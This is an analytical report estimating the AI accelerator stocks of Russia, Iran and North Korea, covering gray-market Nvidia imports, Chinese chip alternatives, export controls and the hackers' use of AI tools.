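The low total is hard to believe, because Bloomberg's trade data would have to overstate Shreya's sales fifteenfold. The high total generously assumes that no shipment appears in two rows and that every unrecorded server was a top model. Sberbank or Yandex may well own some of Shreya's H100s, but the table counts them only once, at import.

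A calculation from different sources gives Russia about 17,000 H100-equivalents, close to the middle estimate. A team at ITMO, a university in St. Petersburg, puts the gap in computing power between the United States and Russia at 660 to 1, according to Компьютерра's *Российские LLM закрепились в топе локальных задач* (2026). The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. About three-quarters of the cluster performance that Epoch AI had counted by May 2025 was in the United States. Applying that share to 15 million gives the United States 11.25 million, and dividing by 660 gives the figure for Russia. The agreement may be luck, since the magazine doesn't explain what the ITMO team counted.

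### Next to one American cluster

On the middle estimate, all the AI hardware in Russia comes to about 1 percent of the computing power planned for Colossus 2, a single site that Elon Musk's company xAI owns and has been building in Memphis. On the high estimate, it comes to about 2 percent. Epoch AI's 2025 list gives the site's planned size as 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 accelerators, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

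Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* described an earlier Russian proposal for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. On the middle estimate, Russia now has about enough computing power in total for one of these.

The trade in smuggled chips is also much larger in China than in Russia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The low end of Epoch's range, 290,000, is ten times the high estimate for Russia. The median estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in total, more than a hundred times Russia's total.

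German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, nevertheless said in September 2026 that Russian models were only about six months behind Chinese ones. He blamed the gap on a shortage of computing power, as Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reports. He said developers improve a model by trying many designs, settings and training methods, and Chinese companies have enough accelerators to run many of these experiments at once. The explanation is sound, but six months seems too short a lag for a hundredfold difference in hardware. Gref was describing his own company's models. Most Russian developers also start from published Chinese models, which saves them much of the computing.

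### Is the supply drying up?

Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that gray-market imports had fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) gives the same figures but credits them to Kodik, a Russian AI firm, and adds that delivery times have grown from two months to six. The CNews item came out four months after bne IntelliNews cited Novaya Gazeta, and it reads like a company announcement. Kodik may have been the newspaper's source or may have repeated its numbers, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence. Neither bne's summary nor the CNews item explains who counted the servers, or whether a machine with one small card counts the same as one with eight H100s.

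If the figure is right, Russia's stock has almost stopped growing. Fifty servers a year, each with eight of Nvidia's newest accelerators, would add about 1,000 H100-equivalents annually, or 7 percent of the middle estimate of that stock.

Russian customs data can't settle the question. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that about 180 categories of goods disappeared from the central import database at the end of 2024. They include computers, integrated circuits, routers and machinery for making chips, all of which Western governments restrict. To check whether importers had relabeled their goods, the journalists looked at companies that had dealt only in a narrow range of products, such as microchips. Relabeling would have moved their turnover to another category, but the companies vanished from the database altogether. Tax records gave no sign that they were closing or shrinking.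 The Insider concluded that the authorities were hiding the shipments to protect foreign suppliers from sanctions.

A zero in the database for 2025 and 2026 is therefore no evidence that imports have stopped. The figure of "dozens" can't come from those records alone, because they would show no servers at all. It more likely comes from traders, who know their own orders and hear about their competitors' orders. Traders can notice a trend this way but can't measure it well, and they would be unlikely to hear about a shipment that a state buyer wanted to keep secret.

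Customs data already showed a drop in 2024 that the missing categories don't explain. The Atlantic Council cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 percent lower that year than before the war, though this figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. Notebookcheck reports that, according to customs data, imports of ordinary processors fell to roughly 20,000 Intel chips and 17,000 AMD chips. Yet Shreya's sales also took place in 2024, as supposedly did sales of thousands of other servers.

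Much of the contradiction may come from accelerators that arrived inside finished servers, which a count of imported chips misses. The processor figures themselves also look too low, since Rikor's reported purchases alone were over three times the number of Intel and AMD processors that customs recorded for the whole country. The official data seem to have missed a lot even before the categories disappeared.

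Sellers and officials give a better idea of the trend. According to www1.ru's *Russian gadgets are changing before our eyes* (2026), Alexander Filchenkov of Graviton, a Russian computer maker, said that the market for servers and storage grew in 2024 but shrank by 21 to 25 percent in 2025 because imported components were hard to get. Russia's trade minister, Anton Alikhanov, said that parallel imports, the Russian term for gray-market goods, fell by nearly half in 2025. His figure covers all such goods, including smartphones, not just servers. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) attributes the fall to tighter Russian government controls and disruption at the borders.

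Prices may have risen too. The ITMO researchers say parallel imports cost twice as much as buying directly. Shreya's servers were priced only about 15 percent above an American comparison price when they left India in 2024. Either the markup has grown since then or Russian importers add most of it.

Supply has therefore probably fallen, but a fall of a quarter or a half would leave Russia with far more servers than a fall of 99 percent. The supply of AI servers may have fallen further than that of ordinary ones, because Western investigators watch them more closely and the largest known supplier, Shreya, is now under American sanctions. Demand has not fallen. Customers of Russian cloud companies used about six times as much GPU capacity in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews, though much of that may have been on small cards. Even if imports stopped, the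 accelerators already in Russia would keep running. An H100 that arrived in 2024 should work for several more years.

### Money, electricity and the grid

According to bne IntelliNews, Russian companies have a combined budget of $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan capital spending of $635 billion to $665 billion in 2026. The American total is more than 200 times the Russian one, though it includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

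The same budget is large relative to Russia's existing stock. *Топовые вычислительные системы для суперкомпьютинга и ИИ* (Егоршев, 2026), a set of slides on supercomputing, gives a rule of thumb that an H200- or B200-class accelerator costs about $50,000 and draws about 1 kilowatt. At that price the budget would buy 30,000 to 50,000 accelerators. If gray-market accelerators cost twice as much, it would still buy 15,000 to 25,000, at least as many as Russia has now on the middle estimate. Russian buyers could evidently afford more accelerators than they have been able to find, which suggests that export controls limit the stock more than the budget does.

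Electricity limits Russia's ability to add AI chips more than its ability to run the ones it has. All of Russia's data centers together have a capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about the same as xAI's campus near Memphis, which already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. But at about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 15,000 H100s need only about 19 megawatts, less than 2 percent of Russia's capacity. Even the high estimate of the stock would need only 35 megawatts, which the state could easily free up by switching off something else.

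New sites are harder to power. Utilities in the Moscow region, where most of Russia's AI developers are based, are refusing to connect new data centers because the grid has no spare capacity, according to bne IntelliNews. A building for 50,000 modern accelerators would need about 50 megawatts by the rule of thumb, the kind of connection these utilities are refusing. The owner could build in another region or put a few thousand accelerators in each of several existing data centers. Spreading them out would do little to hinder running many separate copies of a finished model, but it would seriously hinder training a large one.

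Vladimir Putin told Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026 that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks, and that overcoming them would take massive new investment. The drone attacks are another reason not to concentrate scarce hardware in one place. Putin has also signed a decree that allows Russian companies to use data centers abroad if the security services agree.

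In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) blames Russia's lag in AI on weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the emigration of specialists, rather than on hardware. One of his examples is Nebius, which Yandex's founder runs from the Netherlands and which sells AI computing power to Microsoft. This explains well why Russia has no equivalent of OpenAI, but it has less bearing on whether a state bank or ministry could use more accelerators if it got them.

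### What China could sell

On 20 May 2026, during Putin's visit to China, Gref told Russian state television that Sberbank hoped to run GigaChat, its main AI model, on Chinese chips (Reuters, 2026). He didn't name a chip. In November a person who knew about his discussions in China told Reuters they had been inconclusive. UNITED24 Media reported that Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin declined to give details, calling the talks commercial negotiations.

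VTB, another large state-controlled bank, has got further. T-invariant reports that the bank began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026, in what VTB calls a pilot industrial deployment. It uses them for computer vision, text analysis, speech recognition and generative models. Its deputy president, Vadim Kulik, said they had performed reliably and needed few changes to the bank's systems. VTB has named neither the manufacturer nor the number of chips. The table above leaves out VTB's chips because a pilot could mean a few dozen cards.

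The obstacle for Russian buyers is that Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first. According to bne IntelliNews, this leaves Russian firms waiting for years. In May, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, each a much bigger customer than Sberbank, were all rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese accelerator at the time.

Huawei also can't easily make more chips. American rules keep it from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, so it depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which doesn't have the most advanced lithography machines. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted for China since December 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would go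 to Chinese companies. Production has presumably grown since then, but so has Chinese demand.

Beijing is adding to that demand. Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s are sitting unused in Hong Kong because the Chinese government won't let them into the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Chinese companies that can't get their H200s have more reason to order from Huawei, which puts a Russian buyer behind more domestic customers.

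A small share of Huawei's output would increase Russia's stock of AI computing power by a third on the middle estimate. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the speed of an H100. If Russia received 5 percent of a year's production of 200,000, it would have 10,000 more chips, or about 5,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion understates the chip's value for holding a large model, because it has at least 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. Whether Russia gets such a share is mostly a political decision for Beijing, and 10,000 chips would be a small number relative to China's own stock.

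Beijing may soon have a more formal say in AI exports. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve computing clusters, according to an article that month, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Controls on cluster technology would probably matter most to a buyer such as Sberbank, which would want the manufacturer's help to link thousands of chips into one machine. They might barely affect a bank that buys a few finished servers. The draft could also work in Russia's favor, since Beijing could grant licenses to friendly countries.

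### Moving software off Nvidia

A program written for Nvidia's chips needs some work before it can run on a Chinese accelerator. Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which performs each step of the arithmetic by calling small routines tuned for a particular chip. On Nvidia hardware these routines belong to CUDA, a software platform that the company has been developing since the 2000s. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. The switch can be quick if CANN has a good version of every routine the model needs, but otherwise someone has to write the missing routines or replace the slow ones. Vedyakhin described CUDA as an industry standard that a rival platform would struggle to displace.

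Chinese chips are much easier to use for inference than for training. An engineer who has followed the building of Russia's largest supercomputers told T-invariant that most language models can run on a Chinese manufacturer's own software and return their answers through standard protocols. He thought a bank could quite feasibly add video recognition or similar tasks to its systems, but would find it significantly harder to create its own models. Training uses more kinds of software routine and keeps hundreds or thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so faults that a single server would survive can stop the whole job.

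In November 2026, the Russian IT company T1 published a test of more than 20 AI models on several kinds of accelerator and found no full replacement for Nvidia, according to Компьютерра's *Альтернативы NVIDIA уже выгоднее в отдельных ИИ-задачах, но не полная замена* (2026). But for assistants that work with documents or search a company's knowledge base, inference on rival chips sometimes cost 2 to 2.5 times less than on Nvidia's, with answers of similar quality. T1 estimated that the total cost of ownership could fall by up to 25 percent.

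These results are encouraging for Russian buyers, but they come from a company that sells and installs such systems. The comparison may also reflect Russian prices as much as the chips themselves. If T1 used gray-market prices for Nvidia hardware, which are around double the normal price, the markup alone would account for most of the advantage. T1's results are also not fully independent of VTB's favorable report on Chinese GPUs, because The Insider found that VTB appears to control T1 wholly or in part.

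Still, VTB's experience, T1's tests and the engineer's account all indicate that Russian companies can already run existing models on Chinese accelerators but would have much more trouble training new ones on them. Switching to Chinese chips may be easier for Russian companies than for an American company, because most Russian products derive from Chinese models, and Chinese chipmakers have good reason to make their software support those models.

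### Russian-made accelerators

The Russian government would prefer domestic chips, especially in state systems and critical infrastructure, but it has none to install. In October 2026 a working group of a government subcommission proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in the trusted systems that run such infrastructure because of the lack of Russian graphics processors, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

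Baikal Electronics, a Moscow chip designer, plans to launch AI accelerators around 2029 or 2030. bne IntelliNews reports that the planned chips already lag behind Nvidia's latest products, and Nvidia will have released several new generations by then.

Russia will find these chips harder to manufacture than to design. TSMC was going to make Baikal and Elbrus, the two main lines of Russian processors, at its factories in Taiwan, but it turned the contracts down because of sanctions. Russia's most advanced volume production uses a 90-nanometer process, which the leading manufacturers adopted in the early 2000s and which is too old to make a competitive accelerator. The Chinese factories that could do the work instead are short of capacity for Huawei, and any that took Baikal's order would risk American sanctions for the sake of a small customer. Russian electronics makers told www1.ru that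 they can get simple parts such as resistors and diodes at home, but that complex chips and controllers remain difficult to get.

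## What AI hardware does Iran have, and how does it get it?

Iran has modern Nvidia data-center accelerators, including the H200, but probably only hundreds of them, compared with roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents in Russia. The Iranian figure is a rough estimate from budgets, because officials announce purchases of graphics processors without saying how many they bought. The evidence on how the chips reach Iran is even weaker, because Iranian specialists and foreign journalists describe smuggling but don't cite shipment records like those that revealed Shreya's sales to Russia.

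### Simorgh and the university clusters

Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran launched the supercomputer Simorgh on 16 May 2021. It cost 1 trillion rials, about $4.5 million, and the state news agency IRNA gave its speed as 1 petaflop, or a quadrillion operations a second, according to HPCwire (2021). The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported 0.56 petaflops at launch, with the full petaflop due two months later, and noted that nobody had independently verified the claim. The university also said the site could support 5 petaflops, but it had not installed that much.

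The amount of hardware needed for a petaflop depends on the number format. Scientific supercomputers are usually rated on 64-bit operations, and a petaflop in that format takes 50 to 100 of Nvidia's A100s, or 16 to 32 H100-equivalents. In the 16-bit format common in AI, a single H100 almost reaches a petaflop.

At least one Iranian center seems to measure its speed in 16-bit operations, the format used for AI. Isfahan University of Technology's *The NHPCC*, an undated page about its national computing center, lists 16 Nvidia V100s in a cluster called Panthera and gives the cluster's speed as 2.24 petaflops. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the 16 cards account for 2 petaflops, and the cluster's ordinary processors could supply the rest. In 16-bit operations, the 16 V100s together are about as fast as two H100s. If Amirkabir measured speed the same way,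 Simorgh was about as fast as one H100 in 2021.

Amirkabir has since bought much better chips. In October 2025 its computing center described itself as the only public provider of Nvidia H200s in the country (Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025)). It also claimed 60 percent of Iran's market for high-performance computing services, citing government statistics. The center didn't say how many H200s it had, and it has an interest in impressing customers. But it rents these chips out, so its customers could easily spot a false claim.

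The H200 went on sale in 2024, so Amirkabir must have acquired its chips after the United States extended its controls in 2023 to foreign-made processors bound for Iran. One server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of accelerator memory, twice what the 500-billion-weight model described earlier would need. The word "public" also leaves open whether companies, ministries or the military have H200s that they don't rent out.

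### The national AI platform

Most of what Iran's government has disclosed about its AI hardware comes from Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology. He announced plans for the country's first GPU-based data center by 2025, though DatacenterDynamics noted that it was unclear which GPUs a sanctioned country could use. In spring 2025 he told members of parliament that his office had spent on GPUs a significant part of its resources for the Iranian year 1403 (ending March 2025). Twelve universities and nearly 20 companies were already connected to a new AI platform, according to CISTC's *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran* (2025).

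The government had unveiled a prototype of this national platform with Sharif University of Technology that March. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reported that the designers wanted the platform to keep working during internet disruptions. In August, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran, Afshin said that the equipment for a national "GPU farm" had been procured. He said it would be running by late September, perhaps with a slight delay because of "the country's circumstances" (Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*).

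By June 2026 Afshin was describing the shortage of computing power as largely over. *Iran ranks among world's top 14 countries in AI knowledge creation* (2026) reports him saying that the shortage had long kept Iran from turning research into products, but that "a major investment" had expanded capacity and dozens of technology firms were benefiting. Alireza Karami, a specialist in industrial AI, was much gloomier six months earlier. He told The National (2025) that Iranian models were impressive but small, that matching foreign ones would take far more computing power, and that developers ended up relying on "smuggled chips and second-tier solutions". Karami is probably more reliable on how scarce the chips are, because Afshin was praising his own program.

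Public spending gives a rough upper limit on how many accelerators Iran could buy. Iran allocated $115.6 million to AI research and development in early 2025, with $100 million for project loans and the rest for grants to universities and private research centers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*. At the price of Shreya's servers, about $32,500 per accelerator, the whole sum would have bought about 3,600. But the money also had to pay for salaries, software and buildings. If a tenth to a quarter of it went on accelerators, it bought about 360 to 900, or fewer if Iranian buyers paid more than Russian ones.

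The estimate that Iran's stock is in the hundreds rests on this calculation, which is a weak basis. Afshin's office may have bought its GPUs from a separate budget, and many of them may have been cheap cards. The calculation also excludes anything the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's military, bought for themselves. A stock of a few thousand is possible, but one as large as Russia's would have cost several times the whole announced AI budget.

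### How the chips get in

Dubai has been a center of Iran's re-export trade for decades. Bandar Abbas, Iran's main port, is a short voyage across the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates has dozens of free zones, where foreigners can own a trading company outright and import goods for re-export without paying customs duty. Yle also found Emirati companies among the sellers of Nvidia products to Russia.

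This makes the Emirates a likely route for accelerators, but the evidence is circumstantial. When Simorgh opened, IRNA acknowledged that some of the hardware was imported but didn't say from where. DatacenterDynamics concluded that Simorgh's American chips must have come from the black market. It said Iran had previously bought from third-party sellers and had also used shell companies to order from legitimate suppliers and redirect the shipments. Either method could work through a trader in China or Turkey instead of the Emirates.

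American criminal cases show that Iranian procurement networks exist, but many involve goods other than AI hardware. In July 2026 a Boston jury convicted an Iranian-born engineer of conspiring to export technology with potential uses in military drones to an Iranian company that supplied the Revolutionary Guards (Raymond, 2026, *Iranian-born engineer convicted in US of exporting technology to Iran*). The case isn't evidence of accelerator smuggling, because drone electronics are small and often cheap, and a network that can deliver them can't necessarily obtain a server that costs a quarter of a million dollars.

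Bitcoin mining is a better sign that Iran can import computing hardware in bulk. In 2021 the country's Bitcoin mines reportedly drew 450 megawatts and ran on black-market equipment and Chinese machines, which the sanctions covered less strictly. These machines are useless for AI because their chips perform only one fixed calculation. But they are bulky and use a lot of power, and importers evidently brought in many of them. AI accelerators are harder to get, mainly because their makers and the American government watch the sales.

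Iran can also buy the results of AI computing without importing the chips. According to documents that an intelligence firm gave CNBC, the Revolutionary Guards bought a satellite in September 2024 from the Chinese company Chang Guang, which had used Nvidia chips in China to train the AI model for its satellite system. InternetUA's summary of the CNBC report says Iran later used the system in attacks on American bases. Nvidia replied that it had followed the export rules in force at the time and stopped selling those chips to China in 2023 (Israel National News, *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces*, 2026).

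Iranian hackers have used American models over the internet. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes groups using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to translate, research targets and write malicious code. This takes almost no hardware in Iran, but it works only until the companies notice and close the accounts. Some Iranian users also rent servers abroad.

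### What the war changed

American and Israeli strikes since 28 February 2026 have damaged the universities that hold much of Iran's known AI hardware. A science ministry official counted 44 damaged scientific and educational centers and put the losses at more than 33 trillion tomans, according to *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Press TV converts this to $1.9 billion, which looks far too high. The figure would be about $400 million at the exchange rate that bne IntelliNews used for another Iranian budget figure.

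Sharif University, the government's partner in the national platform, put its war damage at $48.8 million in June, Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди* reports. Whether Sharif lost any accelerators is unknown. The sum could reflect the loss of a large cluster or of a few laboratories, and an eight-accelerator server, unlike a laboratory, is fairly easy to move to a basement before an attack.

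The government's internet shutdown hurt the economy more visibly. In April an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost at up to $40 million a day, according to *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*. Three days at that rate would have cost more than the AI allocation of early 2025. A shutdown cuts ordinary users off from foreign AI services and rented servers, which makes the machines inside the country more valuable. A model already on an Iranian server keeps working without an outside connection, and the national platform's designers had planned for this.

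Recorded Future warns that the blackouts also leave significant gaps in what outsiders can learn about Iran's AI capabilities. It finds no independent confirmation that Iran has used AI on the battlefield.

Power cuts matter less for a stock this small. Iran already had rolling blackouts in 2021, but at about 10 kilowatts per eight-accelerator server, 1,000 accelerators need only 1.25 megawatts. That is a tiny fraction of what the Bitcoin mines drew, and the state could supply it with a few diesel generators.

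The war has probably done more damage to the supply line through the Gulf. Air strikes disrupted the region's ports, and shipments arrived late and cost more. The Emirates also joined the conflict, taking part in strikes and shooting down Iranian missiles and drones, according to American officials cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict*. A government under Iranian fire has strong reasons to crack down on traders who supply Iran. Some traders will presumably continue, since scarcity raises their margins.

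Iran also hit data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates with drones and missiles early in the war, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Missiles struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. By September Amazon had concluded that it couldn't restore the damaged infrastructure, according to a report relayed by Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider Iranian strategy of answering military force with economic harm.

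### American chips across the Gulf

While the war went on, Washington made it much easier to send accelerators to the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, under strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, the figure for the GB200, together they have about six times the computing power of Russia's whole stock on the middle estimate. Only a first batch had reached G42 by the summer. On 10 July 2026, the United States loosened its controls on exports of AI chips, military equipment and satellites to the Emirates (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

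The rule moved the Emirates into the export category of America's closest allies. Emirati companies can now buy advanced chips without the case-by-case approvals that used to take months. Just Security points out that they also no longer have to meet the security conditions Commerce attached to earlier shipments, because those conditions were part of licenses the companies no longer need. The remaining safeguards are the Emirates' own promises and general American export law, which still forbids any resale to Iran.

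Administration officials defend the change by pointing to the Emirates' help in the war and their commitments to prevent diversion. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become a mostly American-owned company, which would give Washington more control over it. The hardware also offers some protection, because Nvidia's 72-accelerator cabinets go into a few large data centers, where the owner would quickly notice a missing one. Iran would also struggle to install a diverted cabinet.

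Just Security argues that the Emirates appear to have made no new security commitments, and that American officials now have less visibility and legal authority over what happens to the chips. It focuses mainly on the risk that Chinese companies will use Emirati data centers remotely, rather than the risk that servers will be smuggled to Iran. It also warns that model weights in the Gulf may become harder to protect from cyber theft. This is directly relevant to Iran because Emirati companies may now host frontier models.

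India's example is also discouraging. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compares the Emirates' new status to India's, and India is where Shreya got the servers it sold to Russia. Those servers had entered India lawfully and were diverted afterwards. The Emirates have many more small trading companies with a history of selling to Iran. But India is on good terms with Russia and saw nothing illegal in the sales, whereas the Emirates have been fighting Iran.

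Large-scale diversion from G42's data centers therefore seems unlikely. Small sales by free-zone traders are a more realistic danger, because they involve ordinary eight-accelerator servers and buyers the manufacturer has never met. Iran has so little hardware that diverting even one percent of the 35,000 chips approved in 2025, or about 875 H100-equivalents, could double its stock.

The war may limit how many chips reach the region. Just Security calculates that a six-month construction delay, higher shipping costs and war insurance would probably make a data center in the Emirates less profitable than one in the United States. But Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said in October that the company's AI plans for the Middle East "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

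## What does North Korea run its AI on?

North Korea's known AI hardware consists of older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips. The published evidence includes no data-center accelerators. It is even thinner than the evidence on Iran, where a university advertises its H200s. Outsiders can't count the machines, so they infer what hardware exists from scientific papers, traces on hackers' servers and statements by South Korean intelligence. These methods would probably miss a small stock of good hardware that the state wanted to hide.

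### Reading the scientists' papers

Some North Korean papers on AI name the graphics card that ran the experiments. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a research institute attached to South Korea's intelligence service, drew on such papers for a report in November 2025. The studies covered face recognition, multi-object tracking, speech synthesis and accent identification, according to Particle.news' *North Korea Using Sanctioned NVIDIA GPUs to Accelerate AI for Cyber Operations*. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) reports that the INSS found North Korea had been developing lightweight methods of this kind since the late 1990s, for settings with little power and data.

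Press accounts call the card a GeForce RTX 2700, but Nvidia has never sold a card by that name. Its RTX cards of 2018 and 2019 were the 2060, 2070 and 2080, so someone most likely swapped two digits of "2070". Cryptonewz's *Banned GPUs Help North Korea Expand Crypto Heists* (2025) attributes the name to a report in the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. Other outlets may well have copied that report, so their agreement doesn't confirm the name. The error could have come from the papers, the institute or the newspaper. The coverage has other signs of careless translation. Particle.news lists one of the institutions as "Pyongyang Lee University", which is probably the Pyongyang University of Science, because the Korean word for natural science starts with a syllable that is also the surname Lee.

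If the card was an RTX 2070, it is weak for AI. It has 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of an H100's, and can do about 120 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it would take 16 of them to match one H100's rated speed. One card is plenty for recognizing faces and enough for a small language model, but not for a frontier model. Shops worldwide sold the 2070 to gamers for about $500 new, and a traveler could carry several in a suitcase.

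A June 2026 follow-up by the INSS found that North Korea was using older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and cyber purposes, according to Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026). Qualcomm is best known for smartphone processors, which can run a small recognition model inside a phone, camera or drone. North Korean companies already sell products that run this kind of recognition. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a January 2024 study from the Stimson Center's website on North Korea, describes two phones launched in 2020 that recognize faces, voices and text, and a company that advertises security cameras with neural networks. It is unknown whether any of these products contain Qualcomm chips.

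The same study covers a 2022 paper in which two North Korean scientists described a war game where a program learned tactics by trial and error. The paper is detailed enough for 38 North to list exactly what earned the program points: winning the battle, the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and how long it survived relative to the length of the fight. But it contains nothing about hardware. The scientists chose trial-and-error learning partly because they thought it ran faster than other methods, which may hint at scarce computing power, though a simulation on this scale might not need an accelerator.

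Counting papers is no better a guide to hardware. In *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, August 2024), the analyst Hyuk Kim searched an international database with about 800 technical terms and found 161 papers with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023. That put the country 145th out of 160. China had about 860,000 papers. The database leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, including *Information Science*, which published the war game. The search terms also caught papers that used ordinary statistics and had little to do with AI.

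About 70 of the 161 papers had Chinese co-authors, so a graphics card named in one of them may belong to a Chinese university. One of the North Korean authors whose work Kim examined, for example, earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in Shenyang, China. But the papers probably understate North Korea's hardware more than they overstate it, because military laboratories have little reason to publish and authors have good reason not to mention a banned server.

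### Language models on a hackers' server

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency, had run language models on its own infrastructure. Genians had spent months studying logs from a server that the hackers used to control infected computers, test malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI.

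The logs contained traces of three free programs, Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which let people run open-weight models on an ordinary computer without sending their questions to an outside company. There is good evidence that the hackers used at least two of them. Ollama creates a pair of key files the first time it starts, and these were on the server. GPT4All had a database of the kind it makes when a user gives it a collection of documents to search before it answers. Genians thinks the hackers wanted to search stolen files this way. The hackers had also collected Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model, which could transcribe stolen recordings.

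Genians doesn't name any language model the hackers ran. Ollama can run many, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, but the key files don't show which one a user chose. Genians treats a list of models stored by GPT4All as a clue to the ones in use, but the program normally downloads that list as a catalog of available models, so it is weak evidence of what the hackers picked.

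The hardware is just as uncertain. The hackers had saved add-ons for versions 11 and 12 of Nvidia's CUDA software. The add-ons require an Nvidia card, so the hackers probably had one or expected to get one. But the add-ons work with gaming cards as well as data-center accelerators, and the hackers may have downloaded them without using them. All three programs can also run a small model slowly on an ordinary processor.

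Even the machine's location is unclear. Kimsuky's control addresses included one in South Korea, but a hacking group can use a server in a country where none of its members live. Other logs listed a computer's manufacturer as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets. That would suggest the machine came from inside the country, but Genians says the label can't establish who made it or where it was. An earlier leak had a similar problem. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) describes files from an apparent Kimsuky operator who attacked South Korean and Taiwanese networks using Chinese-language tools and Chinese infrastructure.

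The hackers had installed other people's programs and saved Korean blog tutorials on how to use them. News reports such as AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) overstated this work by describing the group as having built language-model tools. Genians found no training data and no sign that the hackers had trained or adapted a model, and judged that they were still learning. They also kept pasting technical questions into ChatGPT, even though this exposed their work to an American company. They would have had less reason to do that if they had a strong model of their own.

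All of this comes from one company that sells protection against such attacks. *The Offline Turn*, by the security writer cyberwarrior76 (2026), calls the finding credible but uncorroborated, which seems right. The file traces are specific, and North Korean spellings in the hackers' typing support the attribution. The company's report is good evidence that North Korean hackers can run a small model themselves, but it doesn't show that they have powerful hardware.

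It also means outsiders will see less in future. Much of what they know about North Korean use of AI comes from American companies that noticed suspicious accounts, closed them and published what they found. A model on the hackers' own machine leaves no such record. For now, though, North Korean hackers get plenty of AI from other people's computers. In November, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reported that Google had found suspected North Korean hackers abusing the AI coding assistants of cryptocurrency firms they broke into.

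### Intelligence statements and a chatbot

South Korean intelligence officials have said more about what North Korea does with AI than about the machines it uses. In 2024 they said they had found North Korean hackers using generative AI to search for targets, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Such activity leaves traces abroad that an intelligence service can detect, but a server inside North Korea may leave none. Readers can't check the evidence behind these statements, and an agency may withhold its best information to protect its sources.

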